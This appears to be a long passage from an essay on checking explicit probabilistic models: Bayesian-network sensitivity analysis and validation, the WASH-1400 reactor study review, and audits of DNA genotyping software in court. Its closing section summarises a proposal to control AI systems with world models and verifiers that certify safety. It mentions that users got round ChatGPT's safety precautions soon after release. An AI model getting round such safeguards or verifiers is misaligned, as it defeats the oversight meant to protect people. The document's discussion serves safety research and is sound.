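A reviewer without outcome data can still ask which numbers would do the most damage if they were wrong. Sensitivity analysis answers this by varying a parameter and recalculating the conclusion. It needs surprisingly little computation. The probability of any complete description of a patient is a product with one table entry per node, so a given parameter appears in it at most once. Adding up such products gives a linear function of the parameter, and a posterior probability is one of these sums divided by another:

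*f*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) / (*cx* + *d*)

*Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013), first published in 2000, proved that this holds for every parameter in every Bayesian network. Dividing all four constants by the same number leaves the curve unchanged, so only three are independent. A program can therefore usually find the whole curve by calculating the posterior for three values of *x*. If a node has more than two values, changing one entry in a row means the other entries have to change too. When an entry of 0.6 rises to 0.8, the usual method reduces the other two from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.15 and 0.05.

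In ASIA, let *x* be the probability of an abnormal X-ray in a patient with neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer. The probability of lung cancer after an abnormal film is then

*f*(*x*) = 0.0539 / (0.0635 + 0.9352*x*)

With the published false-alarm rate of 0.05, this gives 0.49. A rate of 0.02 would give 0.66, and a rate of 0.10 would give 0.34. Anyone can find the 0.05 in ASIA's table, but to learn whether it is right, the clinic would have to count abnormal films among people known to have neither disease. In 200 such people, rates of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 would produce about 4, 10 and 20 abnormal films.

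Sensitivity analysis can also start from a conclusion that looks wrong and identify the parameters that might have caused it. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011, first published in 2002), Chan and Darwiche demonstrated this with their program SamIam on a small fire-alarm network. When there was smoke but no report of people leaving the building, the network gave fire a probability of 0.25, and they thought it should be at least 0.5. SamIam found five parameters that could each be changed alone to raise the probability to that level. Three of the changes were absurd, such as raising the chance that someone had tampered with the alarm from 2% to 80%. The two reasonable changes were raising the prior probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowering the chance of smoke without a fire from 0.01 to 0.003.

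Both repairs give the desired answer, and only records of fires and smoke could show which number was wrong, if either was. The target of 0.5 was an opinion, so tuning a network to match such a target brings it closer to its reviewer's beliefs, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

Chan and Darwiche also proved that when a yes-or-no node's parameter changes, the odds of a conclusion can't change by a larger factor than the parameter's odds. Lowering ASIA's false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.02 divides the rate's odds by 2.6, and the odds of lung cancer double. This limit on the effect of a wrong number is reassuring for middling probabilities but much less so for tiny ones, where a correction that looks negligible, such as from 0.0001 to 0.001, multiplies the odds by ten.

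Varying one number at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives an example with two medical tests in which changing either parameter alone barely changes the probability of disease. An extreme case is a device that fails when exactly one of two switches is on. If each switch is independently on half the time, the device fails half the time, and changing the probability for one switch has no effect. Changing both probabilities to 0.9 lowers the probability of failure to 0.18.

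### Comparing experts' numbers with 200 babies

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013), in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, first published in 1989, tested the calibration of probabilities meant for a planned network. The network was to help doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London diagnose newborn babies with heart disease over the telephone. Three children's heart specialists gave 999 probabilities, as ranges, for how babies with each of 27 diseases would present. The researchers then recorded the findings and confirmed diagnoses of 200 babies.

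They scored the answers with the Brier score, which weather forecasters use:

*B* = ½ Σ (*e*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability given to each possible answer, and *e*ᵢ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the rest. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores close to 1. For babies with aortic stenosis, a narrowing near the heart's main outlet, the experts put 95.4% on heart failure as the main problem and 4.6% on a heart murmur without symptoms. One of these babies had only the murmur, so the forecast scored 0.91. The average score over 3,944 questions was 0.12. Forecasts for some diseases score badly just because those diseases present in many different ways, so the researchers measured reliability separately.

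Most of the specialists' probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. Of 297 events they had given a probability between 41% and 50%, 131 (44%) happened. They expected 30% to 40% of babies with hypoplastic left heart, a severe underdevelopment of the heart, to make grunting sounds, and 7 of 19 (37%) did. The estimates of zero were the exception, because 74 of the 3,210 events given that probability happened.

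The specialists said that every baby with non-urgent heart disease would have a murmur without symptoms as the main problem, but 10 of the 21 babies with this condition had something else. A network using that estimate would have given the correct diagnosis a probability of zero for those ten, and no further evidence could have raised it. Part of the disagreement may have arisen because the specialists were picturing what they would see in their own hospital, while the data recorded what doctors elsewhere reported by telephone. A network for telephone advice would still have to handle those reports.

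The study is good evidence for explicit models in one respect. Because the specialists had written down each belief as a separate number, the researchers could compare it with the observed frequency and use the data to correct it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues treated the range of 30% to 40% for grunting as if the specialists had seen 91 babies, 32 of whom grunted. Adding the 19 real babies gives 39 out of 110, or 35.5%. A wider range counts as fewer imaginary babies, so real data change the estimate faster. But if an expert answers a question only with 0% and 100%, the imaginary sample is infinite and data can never change those probabilities. The researchers were inclined to read every zero as "0 to 4%".

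### Pathfinder against its own expert

Pathfinder's best-known test compared an earlier version, which treated features as independent given the disease, with a later version that had arrows between features. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, ran both on 53 real cases. A pathologist who did not specialize in lymph nodes looked at the slides and entered the features. Nathwani then rated how well each set of probabilities matched his own beliefs, without knowing which version had produced it. The earlier version averaged 7.99 out of 10 and the later one 8.94.

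They also estimated how much a patient would lose by relying on each version. Nathwani rated the harm of each wrong diagnosis in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. The simpler version led to the same best diagnosis as Nathwani's own probabilities in 47 of the 53 cases, and the later version did so in 50. The average loss was 340 micromorts for the simpler version and 16 for the later one. Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so the improvement was worth about $6,000 a case, and it took about 40 extra hours to build. But the whole difference comes from a few cases, and a permutation test gave *p* = 0.08.

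The arrows between features helped partly by changing the questions that Nathwani had to answer. They contributed to the improvement in eight of the 12 cases where the later version did clearly better. In five of those eight, the features in the case did not depend on each other, but Nathwani had supplied better numbers. He found it easier to judge the colour of a cell's interior when he could consider one type of cell at a time.

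All these results measure agreement with Nathwani. Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that the later version was at least as accurate as he was, but a perfect score meant matching his own probabilities, so any mistake he and the network shared counted as a success. They did not use the true disease as the standard because non-specialists overlook or misread features under the microscope, and in a separate study these errors had completely hidden the difference between the two versions. That finding may matter more to patients than the ratings do, because it suggests that for Pathfinder's intended users, community pathologists, mistakes in entering the findings could outweigh a major improvement in the network.

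### QMR-DT on teaching cases and autopsies

Shwe and colleagues compared QMR-DT with QMR, the program whose knowledge it reused, on 23 cases from a medical education series. These are the numbers of cases in which each program placed the correct diagnosis near the top:

| Position of the correct diagnosis | QMR | QMR-DT |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 |
| Top 5 | 21 | 18 |
| Top 10 | 21 | 20 |
| Top 20 | 22 | 20 |

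The difference was not statistically significant, though with 23 cases only a large difference could have been detected. Making the assumptions explicit therefore did not clearly improve or harm the diagnoses. Experts wrote the cases as scenarios, each with a single disease, so the "correct" answer was the one the writer had in mind. Because QMR produced scores instead of probabilities, the comparison used only the rankings. A program can rank diseases well even if its probabilities are far too high or too low.

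In Case 51, QMR-DT ranked the correct diagnosis, thyroid cancer, 57th because it had no link between the contraceptive pill and the hormone T3. Its first choice was subacute thyroiditis, an inflammation of the thyroid that does explain a raised T3, so the team's audit could identify which finding had caused the error.

QMR had no link between the pill and T3 either, yet it ranked the cancer second, because its scoring penalised a disease only mildly for leaving a finding unexplained and most of the other findings pointed to cancer. The missing link was nearly harmless in QMR but serious in QMR-DT, so a reader who noticed it could not have known how much it mattered without running a case. It would also have been hard to notice, because QMR-DT's 4,040 findings form about 8.2 million pairs. The team did not report rerunning the case with the link added, and it gave no such explanation for two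 other cases, in which the correct diagnosis ranked 24th and 103rd.

Heckerman and Shwe (2013), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, first published in 1993, used harder cases with more reliable diagnoses. They took 20 real patients from the *American Journal of Medicine*, whose diseases pathologists had established at autopsy, and ran QMR-DT's noisy-OR network and two simpler models derived from the same numbers. One simpler model assumed that a patient has exactly one disease. The other evaluated each disease separately, so one disease explaining a finding did not make another less likely.

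The noisy-OR network agreed best with the autopsies overall, but in three of the 20 cases it ranked the patient's only listed disease 74th, 116th and 212th. For one patient with four diseases, it gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. For the same patient, the model that evaluated diseases separately put 43 of the network's 50 leading diseases above 0.5, and the single-disease model put none of them above 0.5. All three models used the same medical estimates, so a reviewer who had approved every estimate would still not have known how many diseases were probable in this patient.

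### Testing on new patients

A model may perform well on the patients whose data were used to build it and badly on others. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a different place or period. *A Bayesian Network to Predict the Risk of Post Influenza Vaccination Guillain-Barré* describes a network learned from data to predict a rare nerve disorder that sometimes follows a flu vaccination. The network identified 79% of true cases in data like those used to build it, but 66% in external data. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it, fell from 0.883 to 0.832.

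A network can have a good AUC and still make poor predictions. *Analysis of survival-related factors in patients with endometrial cancer* reported an AUC of 0.849 for a network tested on 104 patients at the researchers' own hospital. The network correctly identified all 24 patients who died within five years, but it also predicted death for 33 of the 80 who survived. It could rank patients by risk, but most of the patients it expected to die within five years survived.

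Few published Bayesian networks come with tests against real outcomes. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) examined 123 papers from 2012 to 2018. Most of the models had no evidence of accuracy on data other than their own, and the reviewers urged more external validation. The published description of Leonelli's bnRep collection mentions no record of whether anyone tested its networks on new cases.

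Reviews of other medical models suggest that this neglect is common:

- *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* found that 100 of 119 studies from 2020 did no external validation.
- *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* counted external validation for 12 of 103 models, none of it by independent researchers.
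- *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases* found that 8 of 19 systems built from medical knowledge had been through a test on real cases, and that six gave no plan for evaluation at all.
- *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* reported a better figure, 46%, though a few popular models accounted for much of the testing.

These reviews cover different kinds of model and count validation differently, so they can't show whether Bayesian networks are validated more or less often than other models. But they give no reason to think that readable models are tested more often.

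### Whether the exact numbers matter

Defenders of large networks can reasonably reply that nobody needs to check QMR-DT's 45,000 parameters one by one if rough probabilities work nearly as well as precise ones. The main evidence comes from *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, in which Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) deliberately degraded parts of CPCS, the network for liver and bile-duct diseases.

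Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, first published in 1996, summarise the main experiment:

1. The team extracted three networks of 42, 146 and 245 nodes, covering two, three and four diseases.
2. It generated artificial patients from the full CPCS network, so that it knew which diseases each one had.
3. It added random noise to the log-odds of the links, the leaks or the priors, at three levels of severity, and made ten damaged copies for each combination.
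4. It ran the patients through all 273 networks and averaged the probability given to the truth, whether a disease was present or absent.

Even the lowest level of noise would push about a third of probabilities that started at 0.8 below 0.29 or above 0.98. Diagnosis still got only modestly worse. Noise in the links did the most harm, mainly by lowering the probability assigned to diseases that were present. Replacing four levels of severity with "present" or "absent" had no significant effect. Henrion and colleagues concluded that getting the diseases, findings and links right matters much more than measuring the links precisely.

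They also acknowledged two reasons why the noise mattered so little. The first is that with plenty of evidence, most posteriors are close to 0 or 1 and hard to move, as Chan and Darwiche's limit also implies. The second is that their score, the average probability assigned to the truth, can stay the same when noise is added to the probabilities. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. Program A always gives it a probability of 0.7. Program B gives a probability of 1 for a random half of these patients and 0.4 for the other half. Both programs score 0.58 (the paper misprints this as 0.56).

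A patient would have good reason to prefer program A, because when program B gives the disease a probability of 100%, it is wrong 30% of the time. The Brier score does distinguish the two programs, with 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B. The experiment therefore shows that noise did little harm *on average*, but an average can hide large errors in both directions.

Later tests found networks less tolerant of imprecise probabilities. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, studied three networks for diagnosing aircraft faults and reported that some were more sensitive than people had believed. Onisko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, tested HEPAR II, a liver-disease network with 2,139 parameters, on the records of 699 real patients. They measured accuracy by how often the network's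 top-ranked diagnosis was correct. Small amounts of noise in the parameters barely reduced accuracy, but it fell steadily once the noise exceeded about a fifth of the lowest level used in the 1996 experiment.

They also rounded the probabilities more and more coarsely:

| Values allowed | Entries equal to zero | Correct, with zeros kept | Correct, with zeros replaced by a tiny probability |
|---|---|---|---|
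| Steps of 0.01 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Steps of 0.1 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 and 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

The last column strongly supports the defenders, because a network with almost no numerical detail kept most of its accuracy. The third column shows where their argument fails. Rounding 0.04 to zero is a smaller change than rounding 0.45 to 0.5, but it turns an unlikely event into an impossible one. If ASIA's 1% risk of tuberculosis for people who have not been to Asia were rounded to zero, the network could never detect the disease in them, whatever an X-ray or laboratory test showed. Experts also make this error without rounding, as the heart specialists did with their 74 "impossible" events.

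Average accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare events. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and a network misses every case, its accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. A hospital might accept those missed cases for a mild illness, but not for one that kills quickly without treatment.

Noise experiments can't reveal a wrong link either. The 1996 team changed the numbers but not the links, and the links were correct by construction because the artificial patients came from CPCS itself. When Heckerman and Shwe instead kept the medical estimates and changed the independence assumptions, the probabilities changed enormously.

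Missing variables are harder still to find. Pradhan and colleagues tested patients who had diseases from outside the network and found that performance fell only modestly. But a network cannot diagnose a disease that it has no node or value for, even if its average performance is good. A missing distinction can also cause errors. Pathfinder's simpler version treated necrotizing lymphadenitis, an inflammation with two subtypes, as a single disease. One subtype always involves dead tissue and sometimes large numbers of plasma cells, a type of immune cell. The other may involve no dead tissue but never has large numbers of plasma cells. A sample with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore rules out both. Because the subtypes were merged, the program still gave the disease a nonzero probability for such a sample, although each probability in its tables could have been a correct average.

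The reply therefore holds for most of the numbers in a large diagnostic network, and it should save reviewers a lot of time. They can skim the middling probabilities and concentrate on the zeros, the very small numbers, the links, and whatever the builders left out. Of these, only the zeros and very small numbers appear in the tables. To find a missing link or variable, a reviewer needs knowledge from outside the network or a patient whom the network misdiagnoses.

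## Outside audits in clinics, courts and nuclear safety

A misdiagnosis can reveal a missing link in a network only if someone investigates why the network was wrong. Hospitals that relied on a network every day would have good reason to investigate, but few have ever relied on one. In their 2020 review of 123 papers, Kyrimi and colleagues listed the lack of adoption among the neglected problems of medical Bayesian networks. They described a gap between an accurate network and one that is useful in a clinic. They also criticised builders for developing networks by ad hoc methods and describing them in ways that made them hard to understand.

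Physicians had said they wanted explanations, but explanations did not increase clinicians' trust in the coagulopathy network, so poor explanations may not explain why few networks reached users. Hospitals could also reasonably refuse most of the models in the review because nobody had validated them on outside data. Awkward interfaces and a poor fit with doctors' habits may have mattered too, as with the abdominal-pain program. Practising pathologists did use at least one network through Intellipath, a commercial program derived from Pathfinder.

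Two relatives of Bayesian networks have had much more determined critics. Engineers use one kind to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, and forensic laboratories use the other to weigh DNA evidence. Both contain explicit uncertain quantities, links between them and probabilities. We know about these audits because the reactor study became a public controversy and lawyers for defendants facing prison challenged the DNA programs. Models that nobody disputed are missing from this record, whether they were sound or had undiscovered errors. The cases can therefore show what an outsider can find, but not how often explicit models fail.

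### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with a problem in a reactor, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to what might happen next, such as whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or".

Suppose that a reactor loses cooling if both its pumps fail or if the power fails. Each pump fails one time in 100, and the power fails one time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the reactor loses cooling about twice in 10,000.

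A fault tree is in effect a simple Bayesian network. The basic failures are nodes without parents, and each "and" or "or" is a node whose probability table contains only ones and zeros, like "tuberculosis or lung cancer" in ASIA. But engineers mostly use fault trees to calculate the chance of a failure that has not happened, while a doctor using a diagnostic network enters findings and reasons back to their causes. Fault trees also treat each part as either working or broken, although a real valve may leak without failing completely.

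The most dangerous mistake in a fault tree, and one Pratt would have recognised, is to leave out a shared cause of failure. If the two pumps are in a room that can flood, for example, then when one fails, the other might have a 10% chance of failing too. Cooling would then fail about 11 times in 10,000 instead of twice. Each pump would still fail one time in 100, so anyone who checked the pump figures against maintenance records would find them correct. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a Bayesian network that omitted it would be missing an arrow or a node.

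### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate the risk from the country's nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the commission's staff directed the work, which took three years and cost $3 million, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975. The resulting Reactor Safety Study is usually known by its number, WASH-1400. According to the accompanying press release, a given person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

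Critics attacked the study's calculations, and members of Congress had misgivings about its Executive Summary. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some of them had criticised the study, some had defended it and some had not been involved. Few models have been audited as thoroughly. The reviewers spent a year on the work, heard testimony, and had the cooperation of the commission's staff, the industry and its opponents.

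Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the Reactor Safety Study's method sound but the study itself "inscrutable". It was nearly a foot thick, with eleven appendices and no index. Every reviewer had tried to find out how the study team had treated a particular subject, and had been sent from the main report to one appendix and then another without reaching a final answer. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff had already asked for better explanations of the draft's methods and results in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974).

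Where the team had written a calculation out, the reviewers could find exact errors. One calculation concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in, given that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. It worked out two extreme cases:

- If the rods failed independently, all three would fail with probability 10⁻¹².
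- If one rod failure in every hundred involved all three rods, the probability would be 10⁻⁶.

The team then multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. Nothing known about reactors justified this step. The ordinary average of the two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

The square-root formula drew more anger than anything else in the study, although it mattered no more to the overall conclusions than other disputed parts. The reviewers thought this was because it was so well defined mathematically. Critics could prove the formula wrong, whereas in arguments about engineering judgement each side could only insist that the other was mistaken. The formula was easier to attack because it was explicit, which is what an auditor would want.

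The reviewers caught another error in the study's claims about water contamination. Rasmussen's team had written that if contaminated groundwater reached a fairly small river, the concentration of radioactive strontium would stay well below the permitted level. But the study's own figures, a release of more than 100 curies a day and a river carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water a second, give a concentration about ten times the limit for drinking water at the time. In the earthquake analysis, the reviewers found that the team had forgotten to allow for the number of different pairs of safety systems that could fail together.

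Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study's weak treatment of common-cause failures lowered the figure. It also gave operators little credit for improvising, as they had done when a fire disabled equipment at the Browns Ferry plant, and this raised the figure. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the study had understated its margins of error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the industry's research institute, argued that the results were too optimistic by a factor of four at most and were probably pessimistic.

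Part of the difficulty was finding people to check the study, because much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, where the reviewers thought there were "surely some inhibitions" about criticising it. The authors also resisted some valid comments. One company's reviewer told the Lewis group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft were still in the final version.

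### What the regulator did next

The commission accepted the findings in January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. The commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of an accident as reliable. Its staff could send out copies of the study only with the Lewis report.

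But the commission also wanted its staff to use the method more. They could use it to compare the importance of different accidents, or to compare two designs, provided they took account of the criticisms. They could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities. This was sensible because many errors in a model affect two options about equally, so they largely cancel in a comparison.

The comparisons had already proved useful. While working on the study, Rasmussen's team had found that a problem with check valves contributed most to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and the owners of the affected plants dealt with it. The study had also ranked human error and small coolant leaks among the important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three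 Mile Island plant, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted.

Peer review of reactor models is now routine in the United States. The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.200 applies when a plant owner uses a risk model to support a request, such as a change to its maintenance rules. A team of specialists who did not build the model compares it with a detailed engineering standard. They examine samples of the model instead of recalculating all of it, and record shortcomings for the owner to correct. Many of these reviewers work for other plants or for contractors, so the industry does much of its own checking.

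Even with a common standard, people still argue about what belongs in a model. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that plants' risk studies assumed that ageing does no damage, that reactor pressure vessels cannot fail, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. Checking the models' numbers more carefully would not settle the first two objections, because the models left those failures out.

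### How software weighs a DNA mixture

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at about twenty places in the genome, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent, and a laboratory instrument displays them as peaks on a chart. If several people have touched a gun, their peaks overlap. In a tiny sample an allele may fail to appear, which analysts call drop-out, and contamination may add one that does not belong. Probabilistic genotyping programs consider the possible combinations of contributors' alleles and calculate a likelihood ratio:

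LR = *P*(peaks | the suspect contributed) / *P*(peaks | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A simplified case shows what goes into this number. Suppose a trace comes from one person and shows a single peak, for an allele with a population frequency of 10%. The suspect has this allele and a different one, so if the trace is the suspect's, the second allele must have dropped out. If each allele drops out 20% of the time, independently of the other, the probability of seeing only the first is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

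An unrelated person could produce the same peak in two ways. With probability 0.01 the person has two copies of the allele, and at least one of them shows up 96% of the time. With probability 0.18 the person has one copy, and the other allele drops out while this one appears, which again has probability 0.16. So

LR = 0.16 / (0.01 × 0.96 + 0.18 × 0.16) ≈ 4.2

The program multiplies the ratios for the separate loci. Twenty ratios of 4.2 make about 2.5 trillion, which is why juries hear such enormous numbers. The result depends heavily on the assumed drop-out rate. With a rate of 1% instead of 20%, the ratio for this locus would be 0.84, which is slight evidence in the suspect's favour.

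A Bayesian network could represent the same reasoning, with the contributors' unknown alleles as parents and the peaks as their children. To audit ASIA, anyone who has its graph and tables can load them into several software packages and check that the answers agree. But a genotyping program also has to model peak heights and search a huge number of combinations, and much of its model exists only in its code.

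### An open formula and open code

A published formula lets outsiders judge whether its assumptions are reasonable, but not whether the program carries it out correctly. If a programmer typed a drop-out rate of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the published formula would still be right, but the program would give 1.4 for the locus above, and about 1,700 instead of 2.5 trillion for twenty such loci. An outsider can catch such a mistake by reading the code, or by calculating some answers independently and comparing them with the program's.

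The developers of STRmix, a widely used program from government laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia, keep a public list of its coding faults. By May 2024 the list included fifteen that affected the likelihood ratio. An outside laboratory found the first by repeating the calculations by hand, which it could do because the developers had published their formulas. That fault had a tiny effect, and no laboratory had to correct a report because of it.

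A more serious fault became public in 2015. Queensland's health department had raised a problem with one of its cases in December 2014, and the developers sent customers a corrected version within a week. The fault could arise only in mixtures of three or four people, when the analyst assumed that one known person had contributed and at least one contributor besides the suspect was unknown. STRmix (2016) reported that the South Australian laboratory had found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000 and reissued five reports. In the largest correction, the likelihood ratio fell from about 13 million to 500,000. The New Zealand laboratory flagged seven of its roughly 3,700 profiles and reissued no reports.

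These counts come from the developers, who had a reputation to protect. But they include unflattering details, and the statement gives all six ratios in the reissued reports before and after correction.

Some of the other faults had nothing to do with the published formulas. STRmix samples combinations of alleles at random, and its random-number generator started from the product of the day, hour, minute and second. The hour is zero between midnight and 1 a.m., so every analysis that began then used the same starting number. Another fault arose in extremely long runs, when a count could exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest number the program could store there. In rare cases this could produce a ratio below 1 for someone whose DNA was in the sample, although the program's diagnostics should have warned the analyst. The developers had fixed this fault in one series of versions, then accidentally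 reintroduced it while making the code more efficient.

### New York's program and the Pickett ruling

New York City's medical examiner's office developed the Forensic Statistical Tool and used it in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge gave the defence access to the source code, and Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, examined it. Under certain conditions, the code dropped some loci from the calculation, a step that the published description of the method had not mentioned. The office stood by its results but had switched to STRmix by the time the code became public in 2017. In 2022 a New Jersey appeals court reversed a man's convictions because prosecutors had not shown that experts generally accepted the tool, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research site.

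New Jersey judges had already cited the New York review in a dispute over TrueAllele, a commercial program. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified that the program was reliable, and the defence asked to see the source code before cross-examining him. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court ruled that the defence could have the code, under an order protecting the company's trade secrets. The judges noted that nobody had independently checked whether TrueAllele's code correctly carried out its method. To get access, a defendant must show a particular need for the code, and the court must consider how to protect the company.

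The judges supported their decision with examples of what code reviews had found. One strong example was a breathalyser whose code was found to contain significant errors after New Jersey's highest court ordered an independent review. The judges' account of STRmix is more doubtful. They wrote that analysts discovered its errors in 2015, after its makers had to reveal the source code, but the developers say a laboratory using the program noticed the problem in a real case. Two weeks after the ruling, in STRmix (2021), the developers complained that some of the outside briefs in the case had misdescribed their program. They have an obvious interest, but they name the laboratory and the month. If they are right, the best-known STRmix fault is better evidence for having many laboratories use a program and share what they find than for reading its code.

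### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Later courts have been less willing to insist on a code review. Judge Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, admitted STRmix evidence in a murder case after twelve days of hearings, twelve expert witnesses and more than 180 exhibits. The computer scientists who testified for the defence said that a comprehensive review of the program was essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had read the supporting documents and found them inadequate. The laboratories in the case had used versions 2.5.11 and 2.8.0, and the developers list faults in both. Those faults arise only in unusual conditions or have very small effects, and they did not necessarily affect this case.

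In March 2026 a federal appeals court considered TrueAllele. The program had calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for the DNA on a gun in a bag that also held the defendant's identification. For the court, Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, held that the evidence was admissible although the defence had not received the source code. The defence had received a good deal else:

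- the algorithm behind the calculations
- a chance to use a computer running the program
- the DNA profiles in the case, and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory
- records of how the company had tested the software
- a log of changes to the code, including corrected bugs

The judge thought this was enough for the defence to try to prove the program wrong. A defence expert had testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines, but Bove pointed out that the defence lawyers had not connected this figure to any flaw in TrueAllele, even though their experts had seen its code in another case.

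Running a program on known samples can reveal errors, but finding rare ones takes many runs. The STRmix fault that Queensland noticed affected about one calculation in 1,100 in South Australia. A tester who ran 100 similar cases would have had only an 8% chance of encountering it, and would have needed about 3,400 cases for a 95% chance. The 27,000 profiles could be enough to find such a fault if someone ran a suitable selection and could tell a wrong ratio from a right one. Telling them apart is difficult because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a complicated mixture. A tester usually knows only who contributed to it, which isn't enough to determine whether the ratio should be 13 million or 500,000, since both point to the same person.

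Comparing programs partly overcomes this difficulty. TrueAllele's owner ran the profiles from the gun through five programs by other developers and got similar ratios. A typing error in TrueAllele is unlikely to have produced the ratio of 11.5 trillion if five separately written programs came close to it. The programs could still share a wrong assumption, such as the number of people who had touched the gun, which an analyst has to choose.

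Other figures in the case were harder to check. Perlin's study with a Virginia laboratory had found that TrueAllele wrongly linked people to samples in 0.005% of comparisons, a rate that laboratories can test by running more comparisons. For a ratio as high as the one in this case, the government's expert estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. Laboratories could never run enough comparisons to test that estimate, which has to come from a calculation that assumes the model is right.

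## Proposals to base AI safety on explicit world models

The figure of one error in 146 trillion is only as reliable as the model behind it. Some AI researchers nevertheless want calculated guarantees for powerful AI systems, because they consider testing alone too weak. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should have to show that such a system is safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices must. Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. The paper notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

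### A guarantee relative to a model

The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier works out whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

The AI itself can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. In simplified form, the certificate states that

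*P*ₘ(harm | the AI's policy) ≤ δ for every model *m* in *M*

The policy is the rule the AI uses to choose its actions, δ is the highest acceptable probability of harm, and *M* is the set of world models under consideration. The formula does not refer to the actual world.

Suppose an AI runs the cooling system from the previous section, with two pumps that each fail one time in 100 and a power supply that fails one time in 10,000. The specification allows cooling to fail at most 5 times in 10,000. If the world model treats the pumps as independent, it predicts 2 failures in 10,000, so the verifier correctly proves that cooling meets the specification in the model and issues a certificate. But if both pumps are in a room that can flood, the true figure may be 11 in 10,000, more than twice the limit.

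Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give a simple way to estimate its effect. If a plan is provably safe according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then the plan is safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. The verifier can't calculate ε, so someone has to estimate it from evidence about the model.

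### Six grades of world model

The paper ranks ways of making a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Its definitions imply that these methods would require very different amounts of reading.

| Level | World model | What people have to read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Nothing |
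| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | The human-made models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that experts in the subject have fully audited | The whole model |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics | The physical laws and the statement proved |
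| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

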